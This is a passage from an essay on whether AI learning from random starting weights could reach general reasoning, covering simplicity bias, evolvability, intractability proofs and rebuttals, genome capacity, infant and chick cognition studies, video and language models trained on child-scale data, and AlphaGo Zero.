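Neural networks seem to have an approximate version of Solomonoff's preference for short programs that takes little computation. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data are far from the patternless problems that dominate Wolpert's average, and that networks share a bias towards simple patterns. They trained convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images, on tables of data in which neighbouring entries have no special connection. The networks still compressed the data well enough to guarantee some success on new cases. Language models also gave higher probability to simpler sequences of symbols, even before training, when their weights were random.

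Chris Mingard and colleagues examined this preference more directly in 2025, using yes-or-no rules with seven binary inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and most have no pattern. But networks with random weights computed simple rules far more often than complicated ones. When the researchers weakened this preference by changing the starting weights, the trained networks did worse on new cases of simple rules.

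So a blank network is biased toward simple rules, and this bias is broad enough to help with very different kinds of data. That supports the case for building in as little as possible. But Damien Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that the bias depends on design choices, such as the function that each unit applies to its input. Researchers kept the designs that worked, so they may have selected for this bias without knowing it. The bias also doesn't guarantee that training will find the simple rule that fits the data.

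### What natural selection can learn

In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant asked which abilities natural selection could produce in a feasible amount of time. In his model, every situation has an ideal response, and an organism carries a rule that determines how it responds. Its offspring carry slightly different rules. Each offspring meets a limited number of situations, and selection favours those that give the ideal response most often.

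Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal rule while the number of generations, offspring and experiences grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of conditions, n. With 100 conditions, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise.

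Rules such as "flee if the animal is large, fast and close" form one class that can evolve. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the others. An organism that flees in response to some irrelevant condition is right 50% of the time. One that flees from anything large is right 62.5% of the time, one that flees from anything large and fast is right 87.5% of the time, and one with the full rule is always right. Each improvement makes the organism right often enough for selection to act on the difference.

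Parity rules can't evolve under the same conditions. One such rule is "flee if an odd number of these ten conditions hold", where the organism has to discover which ten out of a hundred matter. Any two different parity rules agree in exactly half of all situations. An organism whose rule uses nine of the ten conditions therefore scores 50%, the same as one whose rule uses none, so selection doesn't favor it for being close. *The subset parity learning problem* compares such feedback to a box that answers "warmer" or "colder" at random except about once in 10³⁰ presses.

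A student who sees the right response to each situation can learn the same rule easily. Each example gives one equation about which conditions matter, and with 100 conditions, a little over 100 examples are usually enough to find the rule. Natural selection can't do this because it uses only overall scores. Valiant therefore treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. This restriction supports the idea that engineers can do better than evolution, since their machines can use each example separately.

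People can follow parity rules because they can count. Evolution only had to produce a brain that could learn to count, not an instinct for parity. Valiant's theory doesn't settle whether small improvements lead to such a brain, because nobody has defined general reasoning as a class of rules.

Feedback also matters for artificial learners. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, points out that a problem can be computable without being learnable. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. Zhao ranks problems on five levels. At the lowest, no observation can distinguish right from wrong ideas. At the highest, which includes compiling a program and checking a formal proof, a machine can immediately verify every output. Zhao argues that a problem's level is a better predictor of whether bigger models will help than any property of the model. If so,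 reasoning is much easier to learn from scratch in formal proof than in everyday planning, where feedback is usually late and ambiguous.

### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

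Each data point is a situation s, written as n binary digits, together with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

probability that A's behaviour is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |Bₛ|/|B| is the score that guessing would get, and ε(n) is a small margin that shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. A therefore has to do only slightly better than guessing. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and the situations are 100 digits long, a margin of 1/n² requires A to be right only 50.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time, only with non-negligible probability.

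Van Rooij and colleagues used a standard technique called reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a parent scheduling a week of meetings and a child colouring maps so that no neighbouring areas match. If the parent can easily turn the scheduling problem into a map, and the coloured map back into a schedule, then an easy way to colour every map would make scheduling easy too. Since scheduling is hard, there can be no easy way to colour every map.

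The hard problem in this proof is called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get samples of an input x and a yes-or-no answer y. You are guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most k digits always gets y right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems, including scheduling, for which nobody has a fast general method.

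Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. Someone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method samples of x and y, as if x were a situation and y a human response.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program that scores best.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

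If no short program can beat chance, none will pass the test. If a perfect program exists, the learning method will find a better-than-chance program often enough for the test to detect it. So a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that people mistake for a mind. They wrote that such systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive the systems appear. They also argued that engineers can't avoid the problem by building one ability at a time, because if building and combining the parts were tractable, building the whole would be too.

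### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

The proof has a serious flaw, which the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified within weeks of its publication. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he observed that nothing in the mathematics is specific to people. If the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took the place of human behaviour, the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs. But neural networks have been learning to do that since 2012. The proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

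The mistake is in step 1. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on data about human behaviour, but the reduction uses it on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which could come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those data. In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues do require the method to work whatever the source of the data. That requirement makes the proof valid, but the proof then shows only that no fast method can learn everything that is efficiently computable, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

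This also undermines the claim that the theorem's generous conditions make it a lower limit on the real difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by asking her to learn from every possible source.

A proof that a problem is NP-hard is about the worst case, so the problem can still be manageable in the cases that matter. Predicting how a protein folds is an example. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* argues that DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded because the proteins in living things are a small and very regular part of all possible ones. AlphaFold didn't learn from scratch, though, since it used known structures and the evolutionary record of related proteins.

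Someone could try to repair the theorem by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases. People can carry out many algorithms, including encryption, and no learner could predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. Guerzhoy replies that people usually carry out such algorithms with pen and paper. If the data include the intermediate steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data omit the steps or the key, the problem may be impossible, but then it is no longer an interesting test of human-like intelligence. Any repair would also need to define "human-like" precisely and rule out every inductive bias that might suit human behaviour.

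Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is tractable. His paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

### Would the theorem rule out human evolution?

If no feasible process can produce human-like intelligence, it is hard to explain how humans evolved it. The theorem doesn't strictly cover evolution, because natural selection never learned from a record of human behaviour. But evolution couldn't have relied on exponential resources either, since far too few creatures have ever lived to try every possible genome.

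Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, turns this into a dilemma. Suppose that a physical process produced human language, and that producing creatures capable of language is intractable unless P = NP, which would mean that a whole family of problems that look hard have fast solutions. Then either P = NP, or people are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident that a selection effect keeps us from noticing. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the usual belief that P ≠ NP than accept such an accident.

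That choice is necessary only if the problem is intractable, and Guerzhoy's own objection to the theorem gives a reason to doubt that it is. Evolution had to solve one problem in one world, and that problem may not be among the hard ones. Extreme luck also fits poorly with the separate evolution of clever animals, at least as an explanation for the stretch from the first nervous systems to the brains of crows.

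Three of the six people who proved the theorem had already considered evolution in the 2020 paper by Rich and colleagues. That paper examines three theories of how evolution equipped people to think quickly: with a set of simple rules of thumb, a large number of specialised modules, or methods that balance accuracy against effort. For each theory, Rich and colleagues proved that finding equipment that works well enough is intractable in general. They argued that random mutation doesn't help, because randomised searches face the same limits as other tractable computation, and that adding culture doesn't help either.

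They also found that evolution can easily produce a general-purpose reasoner in their model, but can't reliably produce a fast one. A short, fixed program can consider every possible action in every possible situation and choose the best, though it takes far too long to run.

Rich and colleagues say they can only speculate about how people became both fast and fairly general. They would bet that evolution did part of the work and left brains to configure themselves, and they suggest that the world may be "friendly" to cognition and to evolution, in that the problems it presents tend to be solvable. This answer is sensible, but it weakens the 2024 theorem, because a world friendly enough for evolution to produce human minds despite worst-case intractability may also be friendly enough for engineers to do the same.

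### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a broader argument that doesn't depend on computing time. They say that computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment, which mathematics can model only partially. They conclude that no computer will reproduce the behaviour of that system.

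The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run matches the average over many separate runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which a player's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40% each round, with equal chances. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,000, while the median player has about 50 cents.

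Machine learning guarantees usually hold only if a system is used on data with the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so this condition always fails, and good results in training don't guarantee future performance.

That is a fair point about guarantees, but a learner can succeed without one. The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. After watching enough rounds, a simple program could work out the two multipliers and their probabilities, and then give correct odds for amounts of money it had never seen, because the rule stays the same as the amounts change. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. Their argument then depends on showing that human situations have no stable rules for a machine to learn, which non-ergodicity alone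 doesn't establish.

Landgrebe and Smith also review evidence that test scores exaggerate what AI systems can do. For example, OpenAI audited 138 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a faulty test doesn't show that AI systems lack the ability being tested, but they predict that machines won't cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material. AlphaEvolve's improvement on Strassen's method is hard to reconcile with this prediction, since nobody had found that improvement before.

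The physicalist objection to their view is that the brain is a physical system, that a computer can in principle simulate any finite physical system, and that a computer can therefore do whatever a brain does. The middle step is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, after Alonzo Church, Turing and the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed that a universal quantum computer could carry out such simulations. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they can't answer that the mind is something non-physical. They give three other replies:

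- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- A simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with their surroundings, and nobody can obtain these.
- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events, and wouldn't predict an open environment.

The reply about particles is a strong objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but a much weaker one to building a different reasoner. Engineers, for example, built aeroplanes without simulating a bird. The reply about prediction sets a higher standard than general reasoning requires. A person is also just one course of events and can't reliably forecast an open environment, so a simulation that did no better than a person would still be a machine that reasons.

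Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes, and they say that intelligence is this ability. So a physical system can have it. If machines can't, brains must rely on something that no computer can reproduce, and they don't identify what that is. They argue that people can't construct the necessary model, but natural selection produced human intelligence without using any model.

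## What newborns, children and genomes show about built-in knowledge

Anyone who cites people as proof that a blank network could learn to reason assumes that people start out roughly blank. Researchers have tried to check this assumption by measuring the genome, testing babies, raising animals in artificial environments, and giving networks about as much experience as a child gets.

### How much fits in a genome

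The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it can hold two binary digits, and the whole genome can hold 6 billion, or about 750 megabytes. The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared this with what it would take to list every connection in the brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections, or synapses. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 binary digits, so the full list would need

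10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ binary digits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

Some animals have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and listing which ones connect takes about 90,000 binary digits, while its genome holds about 200 million. Its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. Zador concludes that in larger brains the genes must carry rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size.

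The arithmetic limits how precisely genes can specify individual connections, but not how much useful knowledge 750 megabytes could contain, so it doesn't show that people must learn nearly everything. Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person would need a billion binary digits, and the genome can hold six billion. But a learning rule such as "strengthen whatever connections led to a good result" is short, so the arithmetic is equally compatible with genes that specify a learning method and little else.

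Zador infers from animals' behaviour that they know a lot at birth. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Other things being equal, evolution should favour inborn knowledge. An animal that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, because some of the slow learners die during that month. Learning is the better option only for things that change too fast for evolution to keep up, such as where the fruit trees are this year.

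Zador sees evolution and lifetime learning as two nested loops, and he thinks training an artificial network corresponds to both together. He also suspects that reasoning was easier to evolve than the abilities underneath it, because modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago and he knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If he is right, most of what evolution produced is a foundation that people share with mice, and a blank network would have to build that foundation before it could start learning to reason.

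### Compressing a network into a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used two networks to test whether a few wiring rules can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. The large network performs a task, and the small one represents the genome. Every unit in the large network has a label of, say, ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair of units sets all the connections in the large network.

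The researchers trained the large network on its task for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They used this imperfect copy as the large network's starting weights in the next round, and repeated the process 500 times for a network that reads handwritten digits. Because the small network has too few weights to store every connection separately, it has to find regularities in them.

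| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on each task. On the video game BeamRider, a network produced from a genome about 3,500 times smaller than the network itself played almost perfectly in its first game.

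This shows that a small genome doesn't have to mean a blank brain. But the best compression so far is still about 170 times less than the human genome would need to encode the brain's wiring, and nobody knows whether real wiring compresses that well. The method also copied trained weights back into the "genome", as if what a parent learned could change the genes it passes on. Shuvaev and colleagues did this to save computation and point out that it is biologically unrealistic.

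The network for photographs started well ahead of a blank one, but then improved only as fast as a blank network that had reached the same level, so it had inherited a head start and not a better way of learning. A genome for digits didn't help a network learn pictures of clothing, and may have slowed it slightly. The early layers of the photograph network did carry over to house numbers, and when the researchers raised gravity by 50%, a simulated cheetah with a compressed genome adapted faster than one without a compressed genome. So a bottleneck can favour general solutions, as Zador had predicted, but it doesn't do so reliably, and none of these experiments produced anything close to a genome for general reasoning.

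### What babies expect

The best-known claim about what people are born with is the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has developed since the 1980s. It holds that infants have a small number of ancient systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. (The ARC-AGI puzzles assume that a solver has about this much knowledge and no more.)

Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they put a box behind it. In one version, the screen hid the box as it swung up, then stopped when it reached the box. In the other, it kept going through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible version,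 even though it repeated the movement that had bored them. The researchers concluded that the infants knew the hidden box was still there. Psychologists call this knowledge object permanence, and they call the method violation of expectation.

With variations on this method, researchers have reported that infants in their first year expect objects to move along continuous paths, not to pass through each other, and to fall without support. In 2009, Véronique Izard and colleagues played newborns sequences of 4 or 12 syllables, and the babies looked longer at pictures that showed the same number of shapes as syllables.

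Critics question how Spelke's side interprets longer looking. Susan Rivera and colleagues argued in 1999 that infants in the drawbridge experiment may look longer at the impossible version simply because they like movement and the screen moves further in that version. Adding up looking time over a whole scene also loses information. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, cite one study in which infants' looking at a particular region revealed a sensitivity that their total looking time had hidden, and another in which changes in pupil size over time showed reactions that an average would have obscured.

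Replication is a problem too, at least for the claims about agents. A 2007 experiment found that infants prefer a puppet that helps another puppet over one that hinders it. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the test in 37 laboratories and reported in 2025 that about half of the infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. Their study measured which puppet infants reached for, not how long they looked, so it doesn't count directly against the findings on objects.

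A more basic difficulty in identifying what is innate is that a five-month-old, awake ten hours a day, has already had about 1,500 hours to watch the world. Age at testing sometimes clearly matters. Four-month-olds who see a rod moving behind a block seem to expect one complete rod, because they look longer when the block is removed to reveal two pieces. Newborns in a 1990 study looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces all along, although newborns in a later experiment succeeded with a different kind of motion. Looking-time studies show that some expectations appear early, but most don't show that those expectations come before learning.

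### Chicks with one object

Researchers can't raise a baby in a controlled world to settle this, but they can raise chicks in one, because chicks walk on their first day and need no parents. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) used the main experiment of this kind as its benchmark. Each chick hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object it saw was a virtual one that rotated back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see and try to stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. The experimenters had chosen the two objects so that rotating one could change its image more than replacing it with the other. The chicks still spent more time with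 the familiar object, across 11 new ranges of view.

Pandey and colleagues then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around in it, and recorded 80,000 images of what it would have seen. They used these to train transformers that began with random weights and no assumption about which parts of a picture are neighbours. The networks learned by making their responses more alike for images from the same third of a second. All the trained networks did at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the others. Untrained networks did worst, so the ability came from training.

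This result helps the empiricists. Evidently a fairly general learner, given the same views as a chick, can learn to recognise an object from all sides after seeing one object from a few. That removes what seemed a strong argument that chicks must be born knowing something about objects. Chicks also get more experience than "one object" suggests. If a chick's brain learns from ten images a second while it is awake, it gets about 430,000 images on its first day.

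One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers used labelled images, which chicks don't get. They used them to train a simple classifier on top of each network to find out what it had learned. When the labels came from only one range of views, the networks still matched the chicks, and with no labels at all they still beat chance. The learning rule also includes the assumption that whatever you see now is probably what you saw a moment ago. This inductive bias is very general, but it is close to something Spelke would call core knowledge of objects.

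A second set of experiments suggests the opposite. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), eight chicks grew up in a virtual world where objects never passed behind one another, and they still behaved as if hidden objects continued to exist. Another eight repeatedly saw objects vanish behind one screen and reappear from behind another, without exception. They still expected an object to be where it had disappeared. A network that learned only by predicting what it saw would presumably have learned to expect the object behind the other screen.

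The evidence from chicks is about as clear as evidence for innate knowledge gets, though the samples are small and the result may not apply to humans, since a chick has to look after itself on its first day and a baby does not. A network can prove that an ability is learnable from a certain amount of experience, but not that animals learn it that way, and chicks don't seem to learn object permanence that way.

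### Physics from ordinary video

Researchers have tested networks for object permanence in the same way. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, without being told that there are objects. One part of the network learns to summarise what is in the video, and another predicts the summary of the hidden part rather than its pixels, so the network can ignore details like the exact flicker of leaves.

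The researchers borrowed a method that psychologists use on infants. They showed the network, V-JEPA, two videos that were identical except that something impossible happened in one, and measured how far its predictions were from what came next, counting a larger error as surprise. V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. On IntPhys it did at least as well as people recruited online. It detected well when objects vanished or changed shape, but was no better than an untrained network at detecting when they passed through each other or collided wrongly.

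A version trained on only 128 hours of video, less than a baby sees in its first few weeks, still scored over 70% on the properties in that comparison. But the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, which adds up to about 30 years of viewing. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge doesn't have to be hardwired, which seems right for the parts of it that V-JEPA passed.

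How far the result extends depends a lot on the test. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of network on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three small children. On IntPhys 2, a harder test with moving cameras and realistic shadows, their network scored 50%, the same as guessing. A network trained on over 1.7 million hours of other video scored 52%, and people score 96%. Using more video, or video from a child's viewpoint, made almost no difference. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by acting, because they can compare what they do with what they see.

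A correct answer may not show that a network detected the impossible event. Xu and Cai marked where and when that event happens in each video and measured surprise only there. For one network, an early version trained on children's video, this changed the result for 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the network had got the right answer because of errors elsewhere in the picture.

Then in 2026 a different design did much better on children's video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, gave their network a whole frame plus a tenth of the next one, a fraction of a second later, and had it predict the rest. Since the first frame already shows what everything looks like, the few patches from the second mainly tell the network how things are moving. To find the edges of an object, the researchers nudge one patch of it and see what else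 the network expects to move along. After 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking life, the network came close to 100% in most categories of a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or holds things. It did almost as well on 132 hours from a single child. V-JEPA's successor, trained on the same children's video, did not. (The test covered very short events, so it says nothing about object permanence.)

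Performance depended on structure that people had built in. It fell sharply when the researchers hid parts of both frames equally, and they had written the nudging procedures by hand. Aw and colleagues are open about this and call their position "architectural nativism", in which the architecture, the learning method and a few short programs for reading out answers are innate, while everything about the world is learned. They add that such programs are small enough to fit in a genome. In Marcus's terms, they reduced innate knowledge (k) to almost nothing but needed more elaborate innate algorithms (a).

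### Language on a child's budget

Words are a harder test, because a child has to connect them to things. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on recordings from one of the SAYCam children, made between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings contained about 600,000 video frames and, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to give similar internal codes to a frame and the words someone spoke at that moment, and different codes to frames and words that didn't go together. Afterwards it picked the right picture out of four for a word like "ball" about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognised some objects it had never seen, from pictures on a plain white background.

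In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) repeated this with all three children, using automatic transcripts, and it worked for each of them. So a child could learn at least some first words by association alone, without any innate assumption about what words are likely to mean. The networks had a large advantage, though, because they received speech as written words, whereas a baby has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. A two-year-old also does far more with words than match them to pictures.

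In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest on learning grammar, teams train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), large models are usually trained on trillions. The fourth round of the challenge, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), adds Dutch and Chinese. The rules limit words but not computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, and a model may read its text ten times.

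*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores on this year's tests for a model that learns for itself how to divide words into pieces. With 100 million words it got:

| Test | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (BLiMP) | 78.2% | 50% |
| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 55.4% | 50% |
| Keeping track of things as a text moves them around | 22.3% | 20% |
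| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 40.0% | 37.5% |

Machines can learn a fair amount of grammar from as many words as a child hears, which weakens the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. But they barely learn to reason about what the words describe. A twelve-year-old who had heard as many words would find most of these tests easy, but would also have spent years seeing, touching and being corrected. We therefore can't tell from this gap whether machines lack innate knowledge or a body.

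The contests also reward built-in help. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team made its model predict the text's pronunciation in pinyin, the system for writing Chinese in Roman letters. Like any model trained on human text, the contest models learn from people who could already reason, though children do too.

### Byrnes's two-part brain

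If Byrnes is right, people are much better evidence for blank-slate learning than Zador thinks. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series on brain-like AI, he proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume does nothing but run algorithms that learn from scratch. He means that these parts hold nothing useful at first, like a network with random weights or an empty memory. He calls them the Learning Subsystem. They include the cortex, which handles perception, language and planning, as well as the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the amygdala. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is the Steering Subsystem, which he says the genes wire directly.

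The steering part supplies drives and rewards. Suppose it contains a crude detector for two dark spots above a third, and rewards a baby for looking at anything that matches. The baby would then stare at faces, and its cortex would get the practice it needs to learn faces properly without the genes having to encode what a face is. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar proposal from 2016, in which evolution built many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex.

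The theory fits the genome arithmetic well, since a learning algorithm that repeats across the whole cortex takes little space to describe. It also fits Zador's observation that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have much the same wiring. If each contained detailed knowledge of its own sense, you might expect their wiring to differ more.

But some of Zador's evidence appears to conflict with Byrnes's view. Rat pups form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, using the hippocampus, which on Byrnes's view starts out empty. Byrnes could answer that the learning algorithm makes maps but the maps themselves are new, and Zador agrees that each map is learned. So their views differ less than they seem to. Byrnes's definition of "learning from scratch" covers any learner with random starting weights, however complicated, including a convolutional network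 with strong assumptions about images. A cortex could meet that definition and still have a great deal of built-in inductive bias.

It also isn't clear when a brain starts learning. Waves of spontaneous activity pass through the retina before birth, and a learning algorithm could train on them. The chicks that believed in object permanence against all the evidence might have learned it in the egg. The belief might instead come from the steering part of their brains, or Byrnes might be wrong about brains like theirs. Because his theory can accommodate any of these explanations, it is hard to test with newborns.

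In Byrnes's theory, the steering part takes up only about 10% of the brain's volume but holds most of what evolution discovered about how to live. A short list of well-chosen rewards could determine whether the rest learns to reason or learns little. If Byrnes is right, people do show that a learner with an empty cortex can arrive at general reasoning, but the evidence covers only a cortex whose design and rewards evolution adjusted over hundreds of millions of years, in a child surrounded by adults who talk. An engineer who wanted to copy that would need to know what the rewards are, and nobody has yet written them down precisely enough to program.

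## Games and puzzles learned from random starting weights

The most famous systems to learn from random starting weights play games. Board games suit this kind of learning because the rules determine who won, so nobody has to design the rewards, and because a program can play millions of games against itself without a body or a teacher. These systems learned without human examples, though people designed their learning rules. But skill at one game after millions of practice games isn't general reasoning. Puzzles come closer to testing general reasoning, because each puzzle can follow a new rule and the solver may see only three examples of it.

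### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned partly from records of human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (October 2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without records of human games.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, which is a guess about how promising the move is, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Both outputs are meaningless when the network's weights are random.

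To choose a move, the program runs a tree search. It starts from the current position and follows moves it has already explored until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move that led there. It repeats this 1,600 times before each move. Wherever the tree branches, it follows the move with the highest

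average value so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average value of 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.57. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 tries and an average value of 0.55, so it scores 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.75. The search tries B next, because B has done well so far and the search has barely examined it. If further tries of B go badly, its average falls and the search returns to A.

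The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the weights so that, for each position in the game, the network's probabilities move towards the share of tries that each move received, and its value moves towards the actual result. The search usually picks better moves than the network would pick alone, so the network can improve by imitating the search, even though nobody has shown it a good move. The improved network then makes the next search better.

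After three days of training over 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days over 29 million games won 89 games out of 100 against the strongest earlier version. Someone who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000, so even the three-day run used more than fifty lifetimes of practice.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, predicted human moves less accurately than this network but played better.

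AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, starting from random weights for each. Its chess training took nine hours, but in that time 5,000 specialised chips generated about 44 million games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

### What the programmers supplied

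Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero started as a blank slate ("*tabula rasa*"). Marcus thought this was overstated and used his four variables to explain why.

AlphaGo Zero's experience (e) came from its own play, but much else came from people. The programmers gave it the rules of Go and the structure of the board, which Marcus counts as innate representation (r). They used convolution, and they built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference to play. They left this symmetry out of AlphaZero because it doesn't hold in chess. They also wrote the tree search, which Marcus counts partly as an algorithm (a) and partly as a representation. Many of the seventeen people behind AlphaGo Zero had worked on the original AlphaGo, and one was a European Go champion, so they knew what a Go program needs.

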